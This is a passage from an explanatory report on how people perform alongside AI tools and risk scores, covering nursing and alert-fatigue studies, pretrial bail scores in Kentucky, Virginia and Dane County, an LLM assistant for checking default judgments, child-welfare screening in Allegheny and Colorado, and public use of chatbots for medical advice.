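The annotations did not prevent this. Shown alone, they had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. A less prominent display might have done less damage.

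The radiologists who read chest X-rays with CheXpert gave the AI only about a quarter of its proper weight, so a hospital that used their behaviour to predict the nursing students' would have been badly wrong. The two groups differed in training, task and display, and we cannot tell which difference mattered most. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond. The students took part through a course activity, and no patient depended on their answers. Morey and colleagues say their further analyses point to a failure to recognise wrong predictions rather than a lack of effort. Even so, the size of the loss on a real ward could be quite different.

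### Testing a team with good and bad advice

The average result would have looked excellent if misleading predictions had been rare. A team that received the most accurate kind of prediction 95% of the time and the most misleading kind 5% of the time would do about 52% better on average than without AI. This estimate uses the middle of each range and assumes the same unaided score for all patients.

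For this reason, Morey and colleagues recommend Joint Activity Testing. Testers give people and the AI a range of difficult cases together, some of which the AI handles well, some poorly and some very badly, and report the results separately for each level of AI performance. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say the aim is to measure how the team performs as the challenge increases, so that testers can also anticipate situations they did not test. If performance falls slowly as the AI's advice gets worse, people are compensating for its errors. A sudden drop means they are not, a fault that Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls "brittleness".

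Two imaginary teams, each judging 1,000 patients with the same AI, illustrate what an average can hide:

| AI's prediction | Patients | Team A right | Team B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 800 | 776 (97%) | 752 (94%) |
| Middling | 150 | 120 (80%) | 120 (80%) |
| Badly misleading | 50 | 4 (8%) | 28 (56%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

Both teams are right about 90% of patients, but Team A gets nearly every patient wrong when the AI is badly misleading. A random sample of 100 patients would include only about five such cases, too few to distinguish the teams reliably, so testers have to select these cases deliberately. The difference also matters for forecasting. If a change in the patients or the software doubled the number of badly misleading predictions to 100 and reduced the accurate ones to 750, Team A would be right about 856 patients and Team B about 881.

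A forecast also requires knowing how often each level occurs among the hospital's own patients. Deliberately chosen cases cannot show this, so it has to be measured by running the AI on the hospital's records.

Morey and colleagues also warn against simply correcting each fault that a test reveals, since no test finds every fault and a correction can introduce new ones. They would rather help staff recognise and recover from the AI's errors. They acknowledge that their method is slow, expensive and difficult to run, but call testing people and AI together the only reliable way at present to predict the real-world effects of their collaboration. The nursing study does not establish that, because it did not check whether participants' results predicted their performance on a ward. Other kinds of user trial share this problem.

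### Alert fatigue

A test with ten patients also doesn't show how people respond after hundreds of warnings. They may develop alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to alerts, including important ones, when there are too many.

False alarms can make a more sensitive warning system less useful. On a hypothetical ward, 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software flags 16 of them, along with 98 patients who do not have it. Nurses respond promptly to three quarters of the alerts and so reach 12 of the patients with sepsis in time. The hospital then lowers the threshold for an alert, and the software flags 18 patients with sepsis and 245 without. If the extra false alarms lead nurses to respond promptly to only half of the alerts, they will reach nine patients with sepsis in time, three fewer than before.

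Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they failed to notice alerts or processed them only superficially. Some reported seeing patients miss doses or receive prescriptions for drugs they were allergic to. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of continuous patient monitoring, reports that hospital staff sometimes switch alarms off. Of the 48 studies in the review that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones.

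*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process these drugs. Clinicians became more likely to override an alert with each additional one they received. They were more willing to accept an alert when more than 409 days had passed between prescriptions, and the researchers suggest that clinicians could be allowed to "snooze" the alert for a year. Alert fatigue may explain the overrides, but the alerts also appeared when clinicians renewed a prescription, and a clinician whose patient has already taken the drug without trouble has a good reason to override the warning.

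An override rate alone therefore cannot measure fatigue, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also notes. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a median override rate of 87% for warnings about drug interactions. It also describes a hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review judged clinically insignificant. If clinicians there had overridden all the insignificant alerts and no others, their override rate would have been 92%. To tell fatigue from good judgement, a hospital has to count overrides of important alerts separately, just as the formula for team accuracy separates an AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

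Evidence that more alerts cause the change in response is mixed. A British study cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But busy wards may have both more alerts and less time to deal with them. The kidney trials offer little support for a simple form of alert fatigue. In the 2021 trial, the rule produced about 38 alerts per patient, including those that nobody saw, and the burden of other alerts did not explain the deaths. In the 2023 trial, Wilson and colleagues found no sign that alerts worked less well for clinicians who had already seen many (p = 0.48), but this comparison could not detect whether those clinicians were already tired of alerts from other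 systems when the trial began.

The hospital with 48 alerts per admission redesigned its system and cut alerts by 75%, after which clinicians accepted it better. Reducing repetition alone may not be enough. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* estimated the effect of silencing a commercial sepsis model's repeat alerts about a patient for eight hours. There would have been far fewer alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still have been false, so nurses would have had little more reason to believe them.

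## Risk scores and document checks in courts

Many of the risk scores that American judges see when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial follow a rule that anyone can check, as the kidney alerts did. A clerk can work out such a score by hand from a published checklist, so researchers can know exactly how the model behaves. That knowledge did not make it easy to foresee what judges would do with the scores.

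After an arrest, a judge decides on what conditions the defendant may leave jail. Judges are supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe, and they usually decide within minutes. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail, may lose their jobs, and are more likely to plead guilty. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges who could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

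### Scoring a defendant by hand

Kentucky used the checklist below from March 2011 to July 2013. The last column shows the scores for an invented defendant, a man arrested for shoplifting while another case against him was still open. He has a job, moved to the area six months ago, has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime) and once missed a court date in that case.

| Factor | Points | This defendant |
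|---|---|---|
| No verified local address, or less than a year in the area | 2 | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| New offence while another case is pending | 7 | 7 |
| Warrant for missing court, or a missed date in an earlier felony or misdemeanour case | 2 | 2 |
| Missed court date in a criminal traffic case | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 | 2 |
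| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 13 |

A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. This man was therefore rated a moderate risk, but one missed court date in a traffic case would have made him a high risk. The judge saw only the risk level, so the man looked the same as a defendant with 6 points.

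Kentucky then switched to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a checklist of nine factors that more than 40 American counties use. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that its designers derived the points from about 750,000 past cases. The part of the PSA that predicts a new arrest gives 3 points for a pending charge, 2 for being 22 or younger, 2 for an earlier sentence to jail or prison, and 1 each for an earlier misdemeanour conviction and an earlier felony conviction. Violent convictions add at most 2 points, as do court dates missed in the past two years. If the man in the table is 24 and missed his court date last year, he has 5 points out of 13, which the PSA converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. If he were 22, he would have 7 points and a score of 5.

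### Kentucky after 2011

In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature required judges to consider each defendant's risk level and recommended no money bail for those at low or moderate risk. About 90% of cases were in those two groups. The recommendation called for a large change, because judges had set no money bail in only 32% of these cases in the months before the law.

The change in releases was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate by 37 percentage points. It actually rose from 63% to 67%, about a ninth of that. (As 63 and 37 add up to 100, the calculation presumably covers only the defendants for whom the law recommended release.)

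Judges did change the bail they set, however. Albright's 2024 version of the paper estimates that the share of low- and moderate-risk cases without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. Release rose by less because many defendants had already been paying bail and getting out, so waiving it saved them money but did not change whether they were released. If 32% had no money bail and 63% were released, about half of those released had probably paid.

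The effect also wore off. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases and found that judges gradually returned to their old habits. She also found that missed court dates and arrests before trial rose along with releases. The judges' behaviour changed even though the checklist did not, so even someone who had measured their response in the first months would have predicted the later years badly.

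### Why a recommendation changed what judges did

Most judges already knew the risk level before June 2011. Albright used this to separate the effect of a prediction ("this defendant is a moderate risk") from that of a recommendation ("set no money bail"). If a recommendation only informs judges, it should not change the decisions of those who have already seen the prediction it is based on.

Albright compared defendants just below 14 points, who received the recommendation, with those just above, who did not. The two groups had differed a little before the law, so she subtracted the earlier difference from the later one. The law also made judges look at the risk level, which some had not done before, and this could also have affected their decisions. She used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not, to estimate that judges had already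 been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimates that decisions without money bail increased by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

Another test used defendants charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so judges learned nothing from the label. Judges had set no money bail for 66% of these defendants before the law, and the share rose by about 15 percentage points after it.

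Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would be blamed. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. Suppose a judge considers misconduct by a released defendant five times as bad as detaining someone, whether or not the detention was needed. She will set bail when the chance of misconduct is above 20%. If the legislature's recommendation removes a third of her blame for misconduct, the threshold rises to 30%, so she now releases a defendant with a 25% chance of misconduct even though her estimate has not changed. The results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if judges instead felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes.

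### The same recommendation for Black and white defendants

In Kentucky, the recommendation made decisions less uniform between Black and white defendants, although a common argument for scores is that they make decisions more uniform. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores about equally. In Albright's 2024 version, the recommendation raised the share of defendants without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, after adjusting for exact risk scores and other case details.

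More Black defendants had high scores, so the recommendation would have produced a gap of 3.3 points even if judges had always followed it. The actual gap was 9.3 points, and the other 6 points came from how judges used the recommendation.

This could happen even if each judge responded to the recommendation in the same way for white and Black defendants. Suppose that is true of every judge in two invented counties. In the first, with 900 white and 100 Black defendants, the recommendation leads judges to waive bail for an extra 20% of each group. In the second, with 500 of each, it leads them to waive bail for an extra 5% of each group. In the two counties combined, the increase is 14.6 percentage points for white defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants.

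Most of the racial difference in Kentucky arose because judges responded differently to the recommendation. When Albright allowed the response to vary by judge, the difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Kentucky's judges are elected, and Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given them less political cover in racially mixed places, but she does not test that explanation with her data. To forecast the gap, an analyst would have needed to know in which counties judges would follow the recommendation, and the checklist does not include that information.

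### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies, partly to identify non-violent offenders who could safely serve their sentence outside prison. Experts have praised the system as a national model, but *Judging Risk* reports that judges' use of it varies widely. Its survey also found judges divided over whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing.

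The two economists who compared Kentucky's releases with full compliance also studied Virginia, where they found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. This redistributed punishment rather than reducing it across the board, and they found no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended. As in Kentucky, judges appeared to use the score less over time.

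Judges' leniency toward young defendants explains part of the disappointing result. People in their late teens and early twenties reoffend more often than older people, so youth raises the score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they regard young people as less to blame for what they do, and they continued to do so when the score was high. Full compliance with the score would have meant locking up more young people, so a forecast of lower crime based on full compliance assumed that judges would do something they thought unjust.

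The score did not make sentencing more equal by race either. Albright cites the Virginia research as evidence, like her own, that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

The evidence from Kentucky and Virginia comes from comparisons across time, places and groups, so something other than the score may have affected the results. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided this problem with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge would receive the PSA report, with its scores and recommendation. Their published analyses cover 1,891 cases. In each, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home on a written promise to return to court.

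To compare the quality of these decisions, the researchers needed to know which defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released on a promise. They could observe this only for defendants the judge released that way, because those given cash bail either stayed in jail or had money at stake. The defendants given bail also probably differ from the others, because judges impose bail on people they consider risky.

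Random assignment gets around part of the problem. Suppose that the judge decides 1,000 cases without the score and another 1,000 with it:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise | 700 | 720 |
| – later missed court or arrested | 140 | 150 |
| – no misconduct | 560 | 570 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many of the 300 or the 280 would have behaved well. But cases were assigned to the columns at random, so apart from sampling error, both columns must contain the same number of people who would have behaved well if released. The judge with the score released ten more of these people, and therefore imposed unnecessary bail on ten fewer. She also released ten more people who went on to miss court or be arrested, so the total number of mistakes is the same in both columns. This assumes that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the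 judge's decision, which is reasonable if defendants don't know whether the judge saw it.

The researchers could calculate only a range for how well the score would have done on its own. When the score recommended release but the judge imposed bail, they could not learn whether the score was right. They therefore calculated its performance under the most and least favourable assumptions about such cases.

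Showing the score to the judge had little overall effect on decisions and did not make them detectably more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone were generally worse than the judge's, whether or not the judge had seen it. The score also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white than for white defendants. The trial covered only one county, so judges elsewhere might respond differently, and a trial of this size could have missed a small benefit. Still, it shows that giving a judge a score does not always change decisions much, even though a similar checklist changed bail in Kentucky, at least for a time.

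### When an override is not a mistake

The Dane County analysis counts a decision as correct if the judge imposed bail on someone who would otherwise have missed court or been arrested, or released someone who would not. This standard is clear, but it leaves out judges' other aims. A single mother with a 30% chance of missing a court date might lose her children if she went to jail. A judge who releases her may fully accept the prediction but think the harm of detaining her outweighs the benefit of preventing a missed court date.

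A risk score estimates what a defendant will do. Turning that estimate into a recommendation requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, and a legislature and a judge can reasonably disagree about that. The formula for team accuracy given earlier needs an agreed right answer for each case, such as whether a tumour is present in the radiology example. An analyst who counts it as an error every time a judge overrides a sound prediction may be measuring a disagreement about values.

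Departing from a score can also correct an error, as screeners of calls about child abuse have sometimes done. But judges may not always have a good reason to depart from one. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who used scores selectively to justify punitive conditions. Citing a score helped them cope with heavy caseloads, conflicting legal duties, and public scrutiny. A judge who has already decided to be strict may mention a high score and leave out a low one. Such a judge's agreement with a score isn't evidence that the score influenced the decision.

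One way to separate errors of prediction from differences in aims is to compare the judge and the risk score at the same release rate. If a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, we compare her decisions with a rule that releases the 700 with the lowest scores. Because both release the same number, her leniency doesn't affect the comparison. If her 700 commit more offences than the rule's 700 would have, she is identifying low-risk defendants less accurately than the score alone would.

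The rule would release some people whom the judge detained, so their outcomes are again missing. Where a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can estimate those outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released. But the Virginia judge who spares a 19-year-old would still look like a poor predictor on this test, because she deliberately releases him instead of someone less risky. Researchers would have to find out what she was trying to achieve to distinguish her from a judge who misjudges young people's risk.

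### Checking documents for default judgments

Courts also use AI for work in which the right answer depends mostly on what the documents contain. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check whether the company has proved its claim. They review up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, though a case file is about 55 pages long.

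Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a debt that was too old, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the company had asked for more than its complaint allowed, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before the court granted judgment.

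The researchers then built an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it finds the relevant pages and copies out quotes or tables that relate to the requirement. The software checks that these passages appear in the file and discards any it cannot find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites the passages. A reviewer can click on a citation to see the original page.

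To test the assistant, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Three research assistants had judged each case using the same legal guidelines, and the majority answer counted as correct.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
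|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim made in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

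With the assistant, students were right 5.3 percentage points more often on average and took about a quarter less time. They did better than both the unaided students and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. This is unusual because the assistant outperformed the unaided students on every requirement, and in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams in which the AI was stronger than the human typically did worse than the AI alone. But the students' lead over the assistant was only one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not show it to be statistically significant.

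The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On most requirements, though, there were a few cases in which assisted students followed wrong advice and unaided students got the answer right. Overall, correct advice prevented more mistakes than wrong advice caused.

The last row of the table obscures a change that barely affected average accuracy. Eighteen of the reviews involved a request for more money than the complaint allowed. Unaided students caught 61% of these, and students with the assistant caught 94%. But students with the assistant also wrongly rejected 9% of the valid requests, compared with 7% for unaided students, and valid requests were ten times as common. Defendants who would otherwise have paid too much might still strongly prefer that students use the assistant.

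### Whether checkable answers explain the difference

A student who doubts the assistant's answer about the last payment can check the date on the cited page. A judge who doubts a risk score can check its inputs, such as whether the defendant has a case pending, but the file cannot show whether he will come to court. This difference would explain why people corrected the assistant's errors more successfully than judges improved on the PSA's predictions. The default-judgment study partly supports this explanation. Errors fell by 62% for the written-off balance, 48% for the address and 47% for the last payment. Finding each of these facts requires a reviewer to search many pages, which takes much longer than confirming it.

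But the study had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it cannot show how much the citations contributed. Students might have done nearly as well by accepting every recommendation, since the assistant alone was almost as accurate as the team. The kidney alerts were just as easy to verify but did not improve patients' outcomes.

The students and the judges also had different aims. The students had a list of requirements and no reason to want a different result. They did not face re-election or have to weigh a defendant's youth against public safety. If judges had asked the students to consider whether a debtor deserved sympathy, the students' agreement with the assistant might have been much harder to predict, even with every citation included. Having no competing aims may therefore explain as much of the difference as the citations do. An experiment could separate the two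 by giving only some reviewers citations, and telling half of each group to apply the rules strictly and the other half to use their discretion.

Even for document checks, the students' results may not predict what court staff would do. Much of the students' improvement came from no longer rejecting valid requests. On the minor requirements, they accepted 82% of valid cases with the assistant and 69% without it. The court has little room to improve in this way because it rarely rejects requests. It had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with major defects. To help the court, the assistant would have to get staff to reject more requests, but staff with four minutes per case might not open the citations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court, which should also show whether reviewers keep checking the assistant's answers after they get used to it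 being right.

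## Screening calls about child abuse and neglect

When someone tells a child-protection agency that a child may be in danger, a worker sees a risk score computed from the family's records and decides whether to send an investigator. The decision is much like a judge's at a bail hearing. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), American hotlines receive over four million such calls a year. Agencies can't visit every family, and unnecessary investigations can be traumatic, but a child can die if the agency doesn't investigate.

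Two counties offer unusually good evidence of how workers use the scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault showed workers some wrong scores for well over a year. In a Colorado county, researchers randomly chose which families' scores workers could see.

### The Allegheny tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year. State law requires it to investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse. For most others, which usually concern neglect, call workers and their supervisors decide whether to investigate. They have the caller's account and a database covering the family's earlier contact with child protection, the courts and other public services. The database has hundreds of items, too many to review systematically for every call.

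In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. The first version combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the agency did not investigate. The other predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years if it did investigate. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. If one child scored 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scored 10 and 3, workers saw 15. A removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could overrule it.

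### What workers did with wrong scores

The fault was in the live database queries, which sometimes returned zero instead of the true value, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart. Researchers could not ethically have deliberately shown workers wrong scores about real children, as experimenters did with radiologists reading old mammograms.

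The fault created a natural test of automation bias. If workers relied only on the score, they would investigate families with the same displayed score equally often, whether that score was right or wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues first compared 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction to check that workers used it at all. Workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but the tool changed which families they chose. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

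Workers coped well with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers evidently had good grounds for investigating them. Families who should have had the mandatory flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the workers saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

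The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed little sign of discounting overestimates. The 57% is not a rate of over-reliance, because workers would have investigated some of these families without the flag, and a lower score does not prove that a child was safe.

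De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several things that probably helped workers resist wrong scores. Workers had heard the allegation, which the score left out, and could open the original records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so workers trained with it from the start may respond differently. The order of work may have helped too. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed that caseworkers formed their own recommendation before they ran the tool.

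Workers may not have noticed any errors in the scores. A worker who investigates because the caller describes a serious danger will appear to correct a low score, even if she ignores it. The data show that workers did not follow the scores blindly, but they don't show exactly how much the wrong scores changed decisions, because nobody saw the same families with the right scores. Still, an analyst who knew which inputs the fault had set to zero, and assumed that workers would follow the score, would have predicted that they would miss many more children than they did.

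### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They imagined a policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more, and found a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

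| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The imagined policy would have investigated about 59% of these children, whereas workers investigated 47%, so the two aren't fully comparable. But in the original analysis, the workers' gap was smaller at every cut-off Cheng and colleagues tried.

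Interviews with 13 caseworkers and supervisors suggest that this happened because they judged the family's whole situation and made allowances for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant to a child's present safety. Discounting old records would narrow the gap if those records raise Black families' scores more often, whether or not the worker is thinking about race.

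The correction also reversed the comparison between the tool alone and the workers. The tool had seemed 4.5 points more accurate, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. An investigation counted as correct if the agency later removed the child or someone soon reported the child again, but workers were not trying to predict either event.

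Critics similarly object that the tool itself predicts what callers and the agency will do, which may differ from whether a parent harms a child. If people report Black families more readily, those reports raise the families' later scores. The first version also used public assistance records, which the county dropped in 2018. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that families in the system are already over-surveilled and that tools like Allegheny's build in this bias. Some critics fear that the county will eventually automate the decision to save money, though its leaders say the tool never decides alone. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that the county obtained an ethical review before the launch and an independent evaluation afterwards.

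*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical. Two of its three authors helped to develop the tool. The paper compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and estimates that the tool cut a racial gap of about 11 points by 3.3 points, mainly among high-risk families. The table shows a fall of only 0.7 points, but it covers fewer years, counts children instead of reports, and does not adjust for changes in the cases. On either figure, workers with the tool treated Black and white families more alike than the tool alone would have. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' responses to a recommendation widened the racial gap.

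### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies could not show whether children were safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning, reviewed the new reports and agreed on which to investigate, usually about 30%.

Their tool shared some designers with Allegheny's. It predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of placement, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The tool used the family's past records but nothing from the new allegation. Its AUC, the measure used for the chest X-ray software, was 0.76.

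The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams could see scores for a random selection of households, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one. The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which did not depend on the agency's own judgements.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). An earlier version of the paper by Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injuries.

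The benefit may come from a small number of children. The share with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, or by about 20 children. Those values were so far above the average that this drop could account for the whole change in the index. Neither foster placements nor new reports to the agency changed detectably, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements.

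### Better choices without more agreement

Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall. Without the tool, they had investigated high- and low-scoring families at similar rates, and this barely changed when they could see the score. An earlier draft reported a slight shift away from high-scoring families because it included 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that did not use the tool.

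Workers had good reasons not to follow the score. The law requires an investigation of some allegations even if the family has no history, and forbids one if the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect. In the past year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another investigation might achieve little. The score estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care, but the team had to judge whether an investigation would help.

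Yet the teams with scores made better choices about which children to investigate. Among children not investigated, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, although this estimate is only marginally significant. The two groups started with similar risks, so teams with scores must have sent investigators to more of the children in danger. Investigators, who did not see the scores, also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

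An invented example shows how this can happen. A team reviews 100 children, ten of whom are in serious danger, and the tool gives 30 of the 100 a high score:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring children investigated (of 30) | 9 | 9 |
| Other children investigated (of 70) | 21 | 21 |
| Decisions that agree with the score | 58% | 58% |
| Children in danger investigated (of 10) | 4 | 6 |

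The agreement rate is the same in both columns because the team swapped one high-scoring child for another and one low-scoring child for another. An agency that monitored only the agreement rate would conclude that its workers were ignoring the tool. Testing the tool's accuracy would not reveal the benefit either, because the tool has no information about the new allegation.

In the breakdown by score, the only marked change was for Black children with below-median scores. When teams could not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other children with similar scores. This gap almost disappeared when teams could see the score. The finding needs confirmation because the trial included only 170 Black children.

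Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, this rule prevented no more harm than the teams that had the score. But the difference was within the margin of error, and no group in the trial followed the rule. The trial is therefore good evidence that teams did better with the tool than without it, but weaker evidence that they did better than the tool would have done alone.

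### Whether the score redirected attention

Grimon and Mills think the tool helped by changing what workers paid attention to. Workers could already look up nearly everything in the score, but this took effort. The score summarised the family's history in a single number, which may have left workers more time to consider what was new in the allegation and who was caring for the children.

The teams' discussion notes offer some support. A language-processing program sorted the notes into 131 topics and used the topics to predict whether a team had seen a score. Its AUC was about 0.55, where guessing would give 0.5, so the discussions differed only slightly. Mentions of siblings or custody became 4.1 percentage points more common (p = 0.059), and words about time, such as "new" and "prior", became 4.3 points more common (p = 0.039).

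The reduction in harm was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. One would expect this if the tool freed workers to think about difficult questions. But children in these cases suffered more harm to begin with, so any improvement in the team's choices would have been easier to detect there.

The evidence that teams chose better is stronger than the evidence for why. Grimon and Mills picked the groups of words based on how they thought the tool might work, and the notes may differ from what the team considered. They acknowledge that the number itself may not have mattered much, if seeing any score reminded workers to think about the family's history. A trial could test this by giving some teams a reminder to review the history, but no score.

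A second randomised trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found a different pattern in 4,752 reports in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a risk score, decisions moved towards it. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, so children seem to have benefited, although a child in foster care may also be less likely to be reported again.

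## Members of the public asking chatbots for medical advice

In a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, 32% of adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, as reported in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

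In the earlier cases, the user had little influence on the software's input. CheXpert received the X-ray directly, and the child-protection scores came from public records. A chatbot has only what the user types, so even the AI's accuracy, P(AI right) in the formula for team accuracy, depends on the person. A model may nearly always identify an illness from a full description, but a worried person may type only a few words about a headache.

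### A trial with 1,298 people

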